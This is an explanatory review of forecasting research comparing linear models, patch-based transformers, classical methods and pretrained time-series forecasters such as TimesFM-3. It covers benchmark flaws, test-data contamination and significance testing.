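Zeng and colleagues suspected that much of the transformers' published advantage came from direct forecasting, because the non-transformer methods in those comparisons all forecast recursively. They tested a plain linear layer and two variants:

- DLinear splits the window into a 25-step moving average and a remainder, gives each its own linear layer and adds the results.
- NLinear subtracts the last value from the whole window, applies the layer and adds the value back.

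DLinear has twice as many weights as the plain layer but can represent no more, because a moving average is itself a weighted sum. NLinear is a restricted version of the plain layer in which the weights for each step must add up to 1. This means that if the whole window shifts up by 10, so does the forecast, as with instance normalisation. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) describes the successors RLinear, which adds instance normalisation, and FITS, which applies a linear layer to the frequencies in the window.

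| Data and steps ahead | Repeat last value | DLinear | NLinear | FEDformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 | 1.588 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.274 |
| Traffic, 96 | 2.723 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.719 |
| Weather, 96 | 0.259 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.217 | 0.300 |
| ETTh1, 96 | 1.295 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 0.865 |
| ETTh2, 720 | 0.588 | 0.605 | 0.394 | 0.463 | 3.647 |
| Exchange, 96 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.148 | 0.847 |
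| Exchange, 720 | 0.823 | 0.643 | 1.033 | 1.195 | 2.478 |

*Mean squared error; lower is better. FEDformer (2022) and Informer are transformers.*

On Electricity, Traffic and Weather, the linear models' errors were 17% to 30% below those of the best transformer. For exchange rates 96 days ahead, repeating the last value was as accurate as DLinear and far more accurate than any transformer.

The comparison was uneven because the linear models received 336 past values and the transformers 96. Zeng and colleagues chose these input lengths because the transformers they tested got no better, and sometimes worse, with longer windows. When both received 96 values on ETTh1, FEDformer had a slightly lower error than the plain layer when forecasting 96 steps ahead (0.376 against 0.395).

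Two further experiments used equal windows. The first stripped Informer down in stages. At 96 steps on ETTh1, the error was 0.865 for the full model, 0.613 with linear layers in place of attention, 0.454 with only the input encoding and a linear layer, and 0.400 with the linear layer alone. The second shuffled the inputs at random. On ETTh1 this raised the linear layer's error by 81% and FEDformer's by 73%, but Informer's by only 2%, so Informer made almost no use of the order of the values.

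### The reply from patch-based transformers

*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatchTST, which cuts the window into patches of 16 values, each starting 8 values after the previous one, and treats each patch as one input. A window of 336 values becomes 42 patches, including a final one padded with copies of the last value. Attention then compares 1,764 pairs of patches instead of 112,896 pairs of values. On the Traffic dataset, training time fell from 10,040 seconds to 464.

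PatchTST also forecasts each series from its own past, using the same weights for every series, as Zeng's linear models do. Earlier transformers mixed all the series together at each time step. Keeping the series separate improved accuracy more than using patches did. On Traffic at 96 steps, the error was 0.367 with both features, 0.397 with separate series but no patches, and 0.595 with patches but mixed series.

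Nie and colleagues also accounted for the different input window lengths by re-running three older transformers with six window lengths and keeping the best result for each. That barely helped FEDformer, whose error on Traffic fell from 0.587 to 0.576. By their figures, PatchTST with 336 input steps had errors about 20% below the best of the older transformers.

Its lead over the linear models was much smaller. The table shows the best result from Zeng's three linear models in each case, which slightly favours them because a forecaster would not know in advance which one to use.

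| Data | Best linear, 96 steps | PatchTST, 96 steps | Best linear, 720 steps | PatchTST, 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.323 | 0.320 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.367 | 0.464 | 0.434 |
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| ETTh1 | 0.374 | 0.375 | 0.440 | 0.449 |
| ETTh2 | 0.277 | 0.274 | 0.394 | 0.379 |
| ETTm1 | 0.299 | 0.290 | 0.425 | 0.420 |
| ETTm2 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.368 | 0.367 |

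*Mean squared error with 336 inputs; lower is better.*

PatchTST won by 7% to 14% at 96 steps on the three larger datasets. At 720 steps its lead was about 1% or less on four of the seven datasets, and it lost on ETTh1. Nie and colleagues compared it only with DLinear, which made its gain on ETTh2 at 720 steps look like 37% (0.379 against 0.605), but the gain over NLinear was 4%.

### Why published rankings disagree

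Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, later re-ran these models under common conditions, training more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets. They compared DLinear, PatchTST and three newer models, TimeMixer, iTransformer and TimeXer, and gave each up to 40 trials per search to find good settings, including the window length.

No model won consistently. The five models were ranked from 1 to 5 by squared error on each dataset, and their average ranks fell between 2.93 and 3.21, close to the 3 that random ordering would give. The papers that introduced PatchTST, TimeMixer and TimeXer had reported wins in more than 80% of their comparisons. After the researchers added a sixth model of their own, a standard test for differences among the models gave a p-value of 0.95, which means that equally good models would nearly always show differences at least this large by chance.

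When Brigato and colleagues compared five models, small changes to the test produced different winners. iTransformer's average error was 0.57, against 0.71 to 0.80 for three rivals, but nearly all its lead came from one dataset, MotorImagery. Without that dataset, the four models' average errors were between 0.48 and 0.51. On a subset of six datasets, TimeXer won without the 96-step horizon, DLinear without 336, and iTransformer without 720. The fifth model, TimeMixer, had an average error of 2,408 because its training sometimes failed on the exchange rates.

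The expanded version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), covers eight models and about 5,000 networks and reaches the same conclusion.

Uneven tuning explains part of the disagreement with the original papers. Brigato and colleagues found that tuning cut DLinear's 96-step error on Weather from 0.198 to 0.168, or 15%, which is more than most new models claim to gain. Several papers had set every model's window to 96 for fairness, although Zeng and colleagues had warned that their linear models underfit with short windows. Abdelmalak (2025), in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, likewise finds that failing to tune the window for each task can reverse a ranking. In that study, models like PatchTST ranked highest again after tuning, but Brigato and colleagues did not find this.

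Another cause is that some programs, which feed test windows to a network in batches, discard the last batch if it is incomplete. In *TFB*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on ETTh2 for forecasts 336 steps ahead. Their test period held 2,033 windows, so a program using batches of 512 discards the last 497, almost a quarter of the test.

| Batch size | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
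|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing dropped) | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.412 |
| 64 | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.402 |
| 512 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.374 |

*Mean squared error; lower is better.*

The models were the same in every row, but FEDformer was the most accurate on the full test and PatchTST was the most accurate once the batches reached 64. Qiu and colleagues report that PatchTST's own code used the shortcut, so its published figures may be somewhat too good.

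Errors also spread when researchers copy baseline figures from earlier papers. Zeng and colleagues' table lists a mean squared error of 1.420 and a mean absolute error of 2.012 for Pyraformer, another transformer, on the flu data 24 weeks ahead. These cannot both be right, because the mean absolute error can never exceed the square root of the mean squared error, which here is 1.19. Nie and colleagues took their baseline results from Zeng's paper, and their table contains the same pair.

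The choice of datasets limits all of these comparisons. Qiu and colleagues note that older benchmarks used around ten datasets, mostly on traffic and electricity. The four ETT datasets come from only two electrical transformers, recorded at two frequencies, so they are not four independent tests. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking SOTA*, argue that strong daily and weekly cycles dominate these data, so the benchmarks mostly reward learning a repeating pattern, which a linear model does well. They also want tests with sudden changes in level and volatility.

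### Classical baselines

Few of these studies included the classical methods a forecaster would try first. The only simple rule in Zeng and colleagues' tables repeats the last value, which is a very weak benchmark on hourly electricity data because a forecast made at midnight uses the midnight load for noon. They included no seasonal naive forecast or ARIMA model. Nie and colleagues added no classical method, and the 2025 study by Brigato and colleagues compared only DLinear and deep networks.

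Qiu and colleagues included ARIMA and exponential smoothing, but only on 8,068 single series with horizons of 6 to 48 steps. For the long horizons, their classical methods were a linear regression and a vector autoregression, an AR model in which each series also depends on the past of the others. In tests that moved through time, they refitted the statistical models at each new forecast date but trained the networks only once, because retraining would have taken too long. Refitting gives the statistical models more recent data, but a forecaster would also refit them in practice.

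The classical models' results varied widely. The vector autoregression had a lower error than PatchTST on US share data (0.462 against 0.567), as did the linear regression on wind power (0.583 against 0.652). On the flu data, however, the linear regression had an error of 4.856, against 0.835 for PatchTST.

Linear regression was the most accurate method on 929 of the 8,068 single series, more than any other method. ARIMA was the most accurate on 580 and PatchTST on 381. But the regression's average MASE on seasonal series was in the billions, presumably because a few forecasts diverged. ARIMA did about as well as the best network on series without marked seasonality (MASE 1.50 against 1.48) and much worse on seasonal ones (2.83 against 1.45). Given how well seasonal ARIMA models did in the M competitions, the ARIMA models here may have handled the seasonal pattern poorly.

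Saqur and colleagues set plain AR models beside published results on the four ETT datasets. One of them chose its settings automatically.

| Model | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic AR | 0.395 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.255 |
| DLinear, original paper | 0.423 | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.267 |
| PatchTST, original paper | 0.417 | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.258 |
| PatchTST, as a later paper reported it | 0.507 | 0.391 | 0.402 | 0.290 |
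| TimeMixer++ (2025) | 0.419 | 0.339 | 0.369 | 0.269 |

*Mean squared error, averaged over the four horizons; lower is better.*

The AR model beat PatchTST on two datasets and lost narrowly on the other two. It matched or beat TimeMixer++, a model three years newer than PatchTST, on all four. Some pretrained networks in the same comparison did slightly better than the AR model on ETTm1. The two PatchTST rows differ by 12% to 22%, which is more than the AR model differs from PatchTST's original figures on any dataset. A new model can therefore appear to beat PatchTST easily if its developers quote the weaker figures.

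This evidence covers only ETT, where seven series per dataset give a large network little to learn from. On the hourly electricity data, *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) compares a pooled linear regression with classical methods that estimate each series separately. The pooled regression had an error of 537, in the units of the data, compared with 574 for TBATS, an exponential smoothing method for several seasonal cycles, and 868 for ARIMA with seasonal wave terms. On the same kind of data, PatchTST was 7% ahead of a linear model at 96 steps.

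### The Diebold–Mariano test

Many papers claim that a new model improves on the last one by 1% or 2%. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask what has really improved when a squared error falls by 0.003. A forecaster also needs to know whether such a gain would appear in another test period.

The usual tool is the test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It starts from the difference in loss between two methods at each forecast date t, such as the difference in squared error:

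$$d_t = L_{1,t} - L_{2,t}$$

Its null hypothesis, as *fETSmcs* (2022) puts it in an application to exponential smoothing, is that both methods are equally accurate, so that the true average of $d_t$ is zero. The test divides the observed average $\bar d$ by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n}\Big(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\Big)}}$$

Here n is the number of forecast dates, h is the horizon, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is their covariance with the differences k dates earlier. A ratio beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level. Without the sum over k, this would be an ordinary test for independent observations.

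The sum is needed because neighbouring multi-step forecasts share shocks, the same overlap that can mislead ordinary cross-validation. According to *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on a forecasting application, this correlates their errors up to lag h − 1, where the sum stops. The long-horizon benchmarks are an extreme case, because with a 96-step horizon and a new forecast every hour, one unusual hour affects the scores of 96 test windows.

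Suppose two models each forecast 96 hours ahead from each of 2,000 consecutive hours. Model A has a mean squared error of 0.400 and model B has 0.394, a gain of 1.5%. The differences between their errors on each window have a standard deviation of 0.08. If the 2,000 differences were independent, the standard error of the mean difference would be 0.08 / √2,000 = 0.0018, and the gain of 0.006 would be about 3.4 standard errors. If the models were equally accurate, a gain that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so model B would look almost certain to be better.

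But windows that start one hour apart share 95 of their 96 target hours. If the models' hourly differences are independent of each other, the correlation between two windows is the share of hours they have in common, which falls in a straight line from 95/96 at lag 1 to zero at lag 96. The term in brackets is then 96 times the variance, so the standard error is larger by a factor of √96, or nearly ten.

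| | Ignoring correlation | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.0018 | 0.0175 |
| Ratio | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| Chance of a gap this large if the models are equal | 0.08% | 73% |

The 2,000 windows contain only about as much information as 21 separate ones. Model B would need a gain of nearly 9% to reach significance. Real hourly differences are usually also correlated, which weakens the evidence further.

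The problem grows with the horizon. The 2,880 test hours of ETTh2 contain only four non-overlapping 720-hour stretches, so a 1% gain at that horizon is based on about four independent outcomes per series. The test also becomes unreliable, because it has to estimate 719 covariances from a short record, and their sum can be negative. Pooling the seven series helps only a little if they rise and fall together.

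The test also treats the two sets of forecasts as fixed, so it does not show whether model B would still forecast better after retraining from other random starting weights. Checking that takes several training runs.

Brigato and colleagues use a different test, which counts wins across datasets, so overlapping windows do not inflate the sample. Their new model, iPatch, beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, which they report as significant at the 5% level. But they compared 15 pairs of models, and about one comparison in 20 would reach that level by chance.

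## Networks pretrained on other series

The networks described so far learned from the series they forecast, or from other series in the same dataset. A pretrained forecaster is instead one large network trained on a huge, mixed collection of series. Its developers publish the weights, so anyone can forecast a new series without fitting anything. Researchers usually call these networks time-series foundation models and call forecasting without fitting "zero-shot".

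### From a new series to a forecast

Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that one function can forecast many different series, which explains why a network pretrained on other series can forecast a new one. The network's weights stay fixed, so everything specific to the new series has to come from that series' past values.

TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, has 330 million parameters. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes its design, and *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) adds details from the released files. Given a monthly series of 200 values, the software first rescales it with a version of instance normalisation that also removes a straight-line trend if it is strong. It then cuts the result into seven patches of 32 values, padding the earliest with 24 blanks, and appends blank patches for the months to be forecast.

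Twenty transformer layers process the patches. In some layers, each patch draws on earlier patches of the same series, and in others on any other series the user has supplied for the same period. The network then forecasts the whole horizon at once, giving nine quantiles for each future month, from 10% to 90%. The median serves as the point forecast. Earlier versions of TimesFM forecast one patch at a time and fed each one back in as input, so the family has moved from recursive to multi-output forecasting. The user never gets a coefficient or an estimated autocorrelation for the series.

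Google pretrained TimesFM-3 on more than a trillion time points. The first TimesFM, which Sen and Zhou (2024) presented in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, was pretrained on 100 billion. Google Research's model card for the new version, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists a public collection of pretraining series, Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, and synthetic series.

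Amazon's original Chronos rounds each scaled value in a series to one of a fixed set of levels, treats each level as a word, and predicts the probability of every possible next word. Its successor, Chronos-Bolt, uses patches and quantiles. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* that patches of 16 values made Chronos-Bolt much worse at following fast movements in a series than slow ones.

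They also found that the training loss matters. If the next value is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a network trained on squared error forecasts 5, a value that never occurs, whereas the original Chronos can put half the probability on each. This may be why Chronos does better than Chronos-Bolt on chaotic systems, even though Chronos-Bolt is more accurate on standard benchmarks. TiRex, a small model with 35 million parameters, replaces attention with an extended version of the LSTM.

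### Benchmark standings

In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) compare the leading models on two public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. They work at The Forecasting Company, which develops the t0 models. GIFT-Eval's series are recorded at intervals from seconds to years, and its main score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is based on pinball loss. fev-bench has 100 tasks, 42 of which include outside information such as planned promotions. Its skill score is the percentage by which a model's loss is lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast.

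| Model | Parameters | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | fev-bench skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.456 | 0.667 | 48.7% |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | 385 million | 0.467 | 0.685 | |
| t0-beta | 256 million | 0.474 | 0.687 | 46.7% |
| Toto 2.0 | 2.45 billion | 0.476 | 0.696 | 44.4% |
| TiRex-2 | 83 million | 0.478 | 0.697 | 45.5% |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | 0.485 | 0.698 | 47.3% |
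| TimesFM-2.5 | 231 million | 0.490 | 0.705 | 42.2% |
| Seasonal naive | | 1 | 1 | 0% |

*Standings on 22 September 2026, for single models used without fitting. Lower is better for CRPS and MASE, higher for skill. TiRex-2 used different weights for each benchmark.*

TimesFM-3 leads on every measure, and its GIFT-Eval score is half of automatic ARIMA's 0.912. The leading models are close, with only 6.5% between TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2. Model size explains little of the ranking.

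The ranking leaves out blends of several models, though the public leaderboard includes them. *RacineCast-1*, which averages four pretrained forecasters using fixed weights, came first when its developers added it to the leaderboard of 7 July 2026. Combining forecasts helps pretrained networks, just as it helps classical methods.

Pretrained forecasters can also use outside information without retraining. Meyer and Sole's group ran a smaller model, t0-alpha, with and without variables whose future values are known in advance. Over 30 tasks, these variables raised its skill from 36.7% to 43.0%. Including planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut the forecast loss on a German drugstore chain's daily sales by 43%. But the extra variables made forecasts worse on 11 of the 30 tasks, by as much as 15%.

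### Test data in the pretraining set

These scores can overstate a model's accuracy if its pretraining data included the test series. This can happen because developers draw pretraining data from the same public archives as benchmarks. *TS-Arena* (2026), a paper on a live forecasting platform, uses bus and metro passenger counts to show that contamination can also be indirect. A model trained on bus counts for a given month has information about that month's metro traffic that someone forecasting in real time would not have had.

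In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Marcel Meyer, Sascha Kaltenpoth and co-authors (2025) examined how often test datasets also appear in pretraining data. According to Ebrahim and colleagues' summary, they looked at 401 datasets used to test 22 pretrained models, and only about 6% were absent from every model's pretraining data. Even a 0.1% overlap could move the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

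Benchmark organisers and developers have some defences against contamination. On fev-bench, if a task's dataset is in a model's declared pretraining data, the organisers replace the model's result with that of Chronos-Bolt. Google left datasets that overlap with fev-bench out of TimesFM-3's pretraining data. Both defences depend on complete lists of the data and do not catch indirect contamination.

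Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) review earlier attempts to measure the effect in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* When GIFT-Eval's developers retrained Moirai, another pretrained forecaster, without the benchmark's training data, the original version was more accurate on most of the affected datasets. Marcel Meyer's group trained a small transformer with and without related series from the test period, and its error changed by 12% on average. Both comparisons changed the training collection as a whole, so they do not isolate the effect of having seen a particular series.

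Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of having a series in the pretraining data by comparing two groups of neighbouring US rain gauges in the same network. Chronos's pretraining data include daily rainfall from the first group but not the second. The researchers took 299 stretches from the first group and 300 from the second, all from 2010 to 2014, each with 512 days of context and 64 days to forecast. If pretraining on a gauge's record helped, Chronos should have had a lower loss on the first group, but its loss was about 2% higher after adjusting for how hard the rainfall was to predict.

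The study therefore reports an upper limit on the possible advantage. For four sizes of Chronos, the limit is 4.8% to 5.2% of the loss, or up to 5.7% after allowing for neighbouring gauges that recorded the same storms. An independent check against five models whose listed pretraining data did not include these gauges gave a limit of 5.8%. The study could reliably detect only an effect of 11.5% or more.

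The loss here is the one Chronos trained on, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to what happened. MASE would not have worked because about 73% of the days were dry, so the median forecast was nearly always zero and Chronos's MASE was the same as that of always forecasting no rain. Comparing old rainfall with rainfall recorded after the model's release would not have worked either, because the newer rainfall was easier to forecast.

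To find out why the effect was small, Yang and colleagues added copies of particular rainfall records to a training set and continued training six models. The 46-million-parameter Chronos needed about 20 exposures to a record before it forecast that record noticeably better. Two older TimesFM models needed about 10, and Moirai showed no effect after 320. Chronos's original pretraining would have included each day of these records about once and a complete 576-day stretch almost never.

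The limit near 5% applies only to Chronos and daily rainfall. TimesFM responded more strongly to related series, with detectable gains after 40 near-copies of a record or 20 blends of it with other records. Yang and colleagues did not test TimesFM-3. Their design cannot measure the benefit of pretraining on American weather in general, because both groups of gauges would share that benefit.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, found a larger effect for language models used as forecasters. They tested 120 weekly search-trend series before and after June 2024, the training cutoff for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. After that date, Gemini's error rose by 15% and DeepSeek's by 12%, while the errors of two pretrained forecasters, TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai 2.0, rose by less than 2%. Neither pretrained forecaster was trained on data from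 either period, so the series had become only slightly harder to forecast.

### Nine simulated processes

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating the test data in September 2026, after TimesFM-3's release. They generated 200 series for each combination of nine known processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), or 7,200 in total. Every method forecast the next 12 values.

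The researchers compared TimesFM-3 with seasonal naive, Theta, automatic exponential smoothing, automatic ARIMA and the average of the last three methods' forecasts. The classical methods received the correct seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the past values. The researchers fixed the design, the main tests and five predictions before producing any forecasts. The results did not fully support any of the predictions.

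| Process | Result over 12 steps |
|---|---|
| AR(1) | TimesFM-3 at least as accurate as ARIMA |
| ARMA(1,1) | The same, except that ARIMA was ahead with 200 values |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | Small differences |
| Seasonal ARIMA, period 12 | ARIMA 21% to 24% better with 48 or more values |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | ARIMA 4% to 12% better with 48 or more values |
| Sudden change in level | TimesFM-3 slightly ahead |
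| Growth that levels off | Winner depends on the length |
| Demand that is zero 70% of the time | TimesFM-3 ahead on MASE, behind on squared error |
| AR(1) with changing volatility | Tie |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length. Automatic ARIMA was best in 10, seasonal naive in 4 and the other three classical methods in 2 each. Against ARIMA alone, TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 11 combinations and significantly worse in 9. The difference wasn't significant in the other 16, though differences of less than about 6% would usually go undetected. TimesFM-3 did much better against the other classical methods, with 102 significant wins and 10 losses.

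To measure how badly each method could fail, Ebrahim and colleagues divided its MASE by the lowest MASE in the same combination.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without two-cycle seasonal series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
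| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

*A ratio of 1 means the method was the most accurate of the six; lower is better.*

The automatic classical methods performed worst on seasonal series with 24 values, or two yearly cycles. On data generated by an exponential smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, against 1.14 for seasonal naive and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. It did not select a seasonal model for any of these series.

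AICc, the criterion it uses to choose among models, explains much of this. A monthly smoothing model with a level and a season has 15 parameters, counting the noise variance. With 24 observations its penalty is 90, against 7.2 for simple exponential smoothing, so even if the seasonal model is correct, it is chosen only if its residual variance is about 97% lower. Seasonal naive doesn't have this problem because it has no parameters to estimate.

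From four cycles onwards, ARIMA could fit the seasonal pattern and TimesFM-3 could not match it. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input raised its error in seven of eight cases. Theta's MASE on the seasonal ARIMA series rose from 1.94 at 48 values to 4.16 at 200. The seasonal pattern in these series drifts, but Theta estimates one fixed pattern from the whole history.

### The cost of choosing a model

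On short series without seasonality, ARIMA's weakness was mostly in choosing the numbers of lags and moving-average terms. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave an ARIMA model the correct numbers of terms, so that it only had to estimate the weights, it was more accurate than TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 ARIMA combinations. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 values, having to choose the terms raised automatic ARIMA's error by 10% to 14%. TimesFM-3 avoids this added error on short series, but a forecaster who already knows the right model would still do better with that model.

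On the series with many zeros, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 27% below that of the best general-purpose classical method. But MASE is lowest for forecasts near the median, which is zero here, and forecasting zero at every step gave an even lower MASE. A shop that stocked to either forecast would keep running out. The quantiles of the historical values gave a slightly lower pinball loss than TimesFM-3 at every length. The values in these series are independent over time, which is the most favourable case for historical quantiles.

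The other pretrained forecasters were less reliable than TimesFM-3, the only one with a small worst-case ratio. Their worst ratios were 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, compared with 2.22 for ARIMA.

It also depends partly on the comparison. When Ebrahim and colleagues varied the parameters of the processes at random, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to 1.56, against 2.12 for ARIMA. In another version the classical methods had to test for seasonality, and the worst ratios were nearly equal, at 1.55 and 1.58. ARIMA's ratio was lower in that version because the benchmark was weaker, not because ARIMA was more accurate. Seasonal naive had been the best method on two-cycle series because it was given the period, and now it was not.

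### Longer horizons and intervals

Ebrahim and colleagues then extended the forecasts to 48 steps. With the growth process excluded, TimesFM-3 still had a lower worst ratio than ARIMA over steps 13 to 24 (1.39 against 1.60). Over steps 25 to 48, ARIMA had the lower worst ratio (1.41 against 1.80), although TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in a typical case.

The pretrained networks forecast the growth process badly. With 200 values, the series had already levelled off near 200 when the forecast began, and it stayed there. By step 48, the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3, 146 for Chronos-2 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. TimesFM-3's MASE on these series was 8.37, against 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for seasonal naive. The researchers could not establish why, because a network with 330 million parameters has no coefficient to check.

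The 80% intervals from TimesFM-3 contained 80% to 83% of outcomes at each series length, averaged over the nine processes. Coverage for individual combinations of process and series length ranged from 58% to 92%. On average, coverage differed from 80% by 4.7 percentage points for TimesFM-3 and 6.6 for ARIMA. After a sudden change in level, classical intervals contained 97% to almost 100% of outcomes because the jump inflated the noise estimate. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%. On the 48-step forecasts, coverage over the last 24 steps fell to 76% for TimesFM-3 and 72% for ARIMA.

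### M4 and recent economic data

Simulated series are cleaner than real ones, and in one test they were of little use for predicting how models would perform on real data. For each of 1,000 monthly M4 series, Ebrahim and colleagues used the ten most similar simulated series to predict whether TimesFM-3 or ARIMA would do better. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.06.

They then scored the models on these M4 series over the official 18-month test period, alongside the forecasts that entrants submitted to the competition in 2018.

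| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| FFORMA, second in M4 | 0.831 |
| Jaganathan and Prakash, fourth in M4 | 0.841 |
| ES-RNN, first in M4 | 0.848 |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues, third in M4 | 0.849 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Theta | 0.926 |

*Lower is better; Naive 2 scores 1.*

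Four entries from 2018 were more accurate than any pretrained forecaster. TimesFM-3 was level with the entries that placed fifth to seventh, and was less than 1% more accurate than the simple average of three classical methods. The ranking is uncertain, because the sample contains only long series and ten methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The pretrained models may also have seen the test series in training, though that would favour them.

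With only the last 24 months of each series as input, the pretrained models gained an advantage. TiRex had a MASE of 1.027 and TimesFM-3 had 1.046, against 1.096 for the classical average and 1.175 for ARIMA. With 48 months, the classical average had caught up.

The strongest test on real data used US economic series from after TimesFM-3's documented pretraining data ends. Every method forecast 101 monthly series from January 2025 to June 2026, using the previous 20 years of data. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.540. TiRex and the classical average both had 0.556, and TimesFM-3 had 0.607. The differences were not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because it extended recent movements, such as the 2024 interest-rate cuts, too far. So on data it could not have memorised, the leading pretrained forecaster was about as accurate as ARIMA, although its GIFT-Eval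 score would suggest it was twice as accurate.

### Forecasts registered in advance

*TS-Arena* describes a platform that rules out contamination by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. In each round, a model receives the latest 1,000 values of each series and must submit its forecasts before the next value appears. The platform covers 186 series of electricity prices, consumption and generation from Germany, Finland and the United States. Models forecast either one day ahead at 15-minute intervals or three days ahead at hourly intervals.

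The published results come from a replay of 2025 instead of live rounds, but each pretrained model entered only after its release date. The ranking uses chess-style Elo ratings, where the model with the lower error wins each pairwise comparison in a round.

| Model | Rounds | Elo | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1289 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 3,319 | 1270 | 0.682 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1,902 | 1240 | 0.747 |
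| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 5,090 | 1214 | 0.723 |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |
| Seasonal average | 5,101 | 866 | 1.086 |
| Moving average | 5,089 | 609 | 1.431 |

On the usual chess scale, Chronos-2's rating means it would beat seasonal naive in about nine rounds out of ten. The MASE figures cover different rounds because Chronos-2 entered only in October. Chronos-Bolt and seasonal naive entered nearly all the same rounds, and Chronos-Bolt's error was 26% lower. The confidence intervals of the leading models overlap. Two versions of another pretrained model, VisionTS++, ranked below seasonal naive.

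The only classical methods in the table are the three baselines. It does not include ARIMA, exponential smoothing or linear regression, although linear models with long windows do well on electricity data. The results show that most pretrained forecasters beat simple rules on data from after their release, but the table does not compare them with a well-chosen classical model.

### How much history classical methods need

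Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, asked how much training data a simpler method needs to match a pretrained forecaster. On 30 datasets, they compared six pretrained models (two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, three of Moirai, and the small Lag-Llama) with seasonal naive, automatic exponential smoothing, automatic ARIMA and boosted trees. They trained the simpler methods on the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data and recorded the smallest share at which any of them matched the best pretrained model.

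| Outcome | Datasets | Example | Pretrained | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model ahead at every share | 16 | Hourly pedestrian counts | 0.381 | 1.291 |
| Simpler method ahead with 5% of the data or less | 6 | Daily exchange rates | 1.742 | 1.615 |
| Simpler method ahead with 20% or more | 8 | Monthly hospital data | 1.218 | 0.831 |

*The examples show the MASE of the best model of each kind with all the training data; lower is better.*

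On two of the eight late datasets, the pretrained models were ahead again with all the data, so they led on 18 of 30 overall. The six early datasets were mostly smooth series, such as exchange rates and wind power by the minute, in which each value stays close to the last and simple extrapolation is hard to beat. Pretrained models had large leads on hourly or half-hourly data with a strong daily pattern, like pedestrian counts and Australian electricity demand. GIFT-Eval includes many series recorded this often, while Ebrahim and colleagues simulated only short series with seasons of at most 12 steps. This may partly explain why TimesFM-3's lead over ARIMA differs so much between the two.

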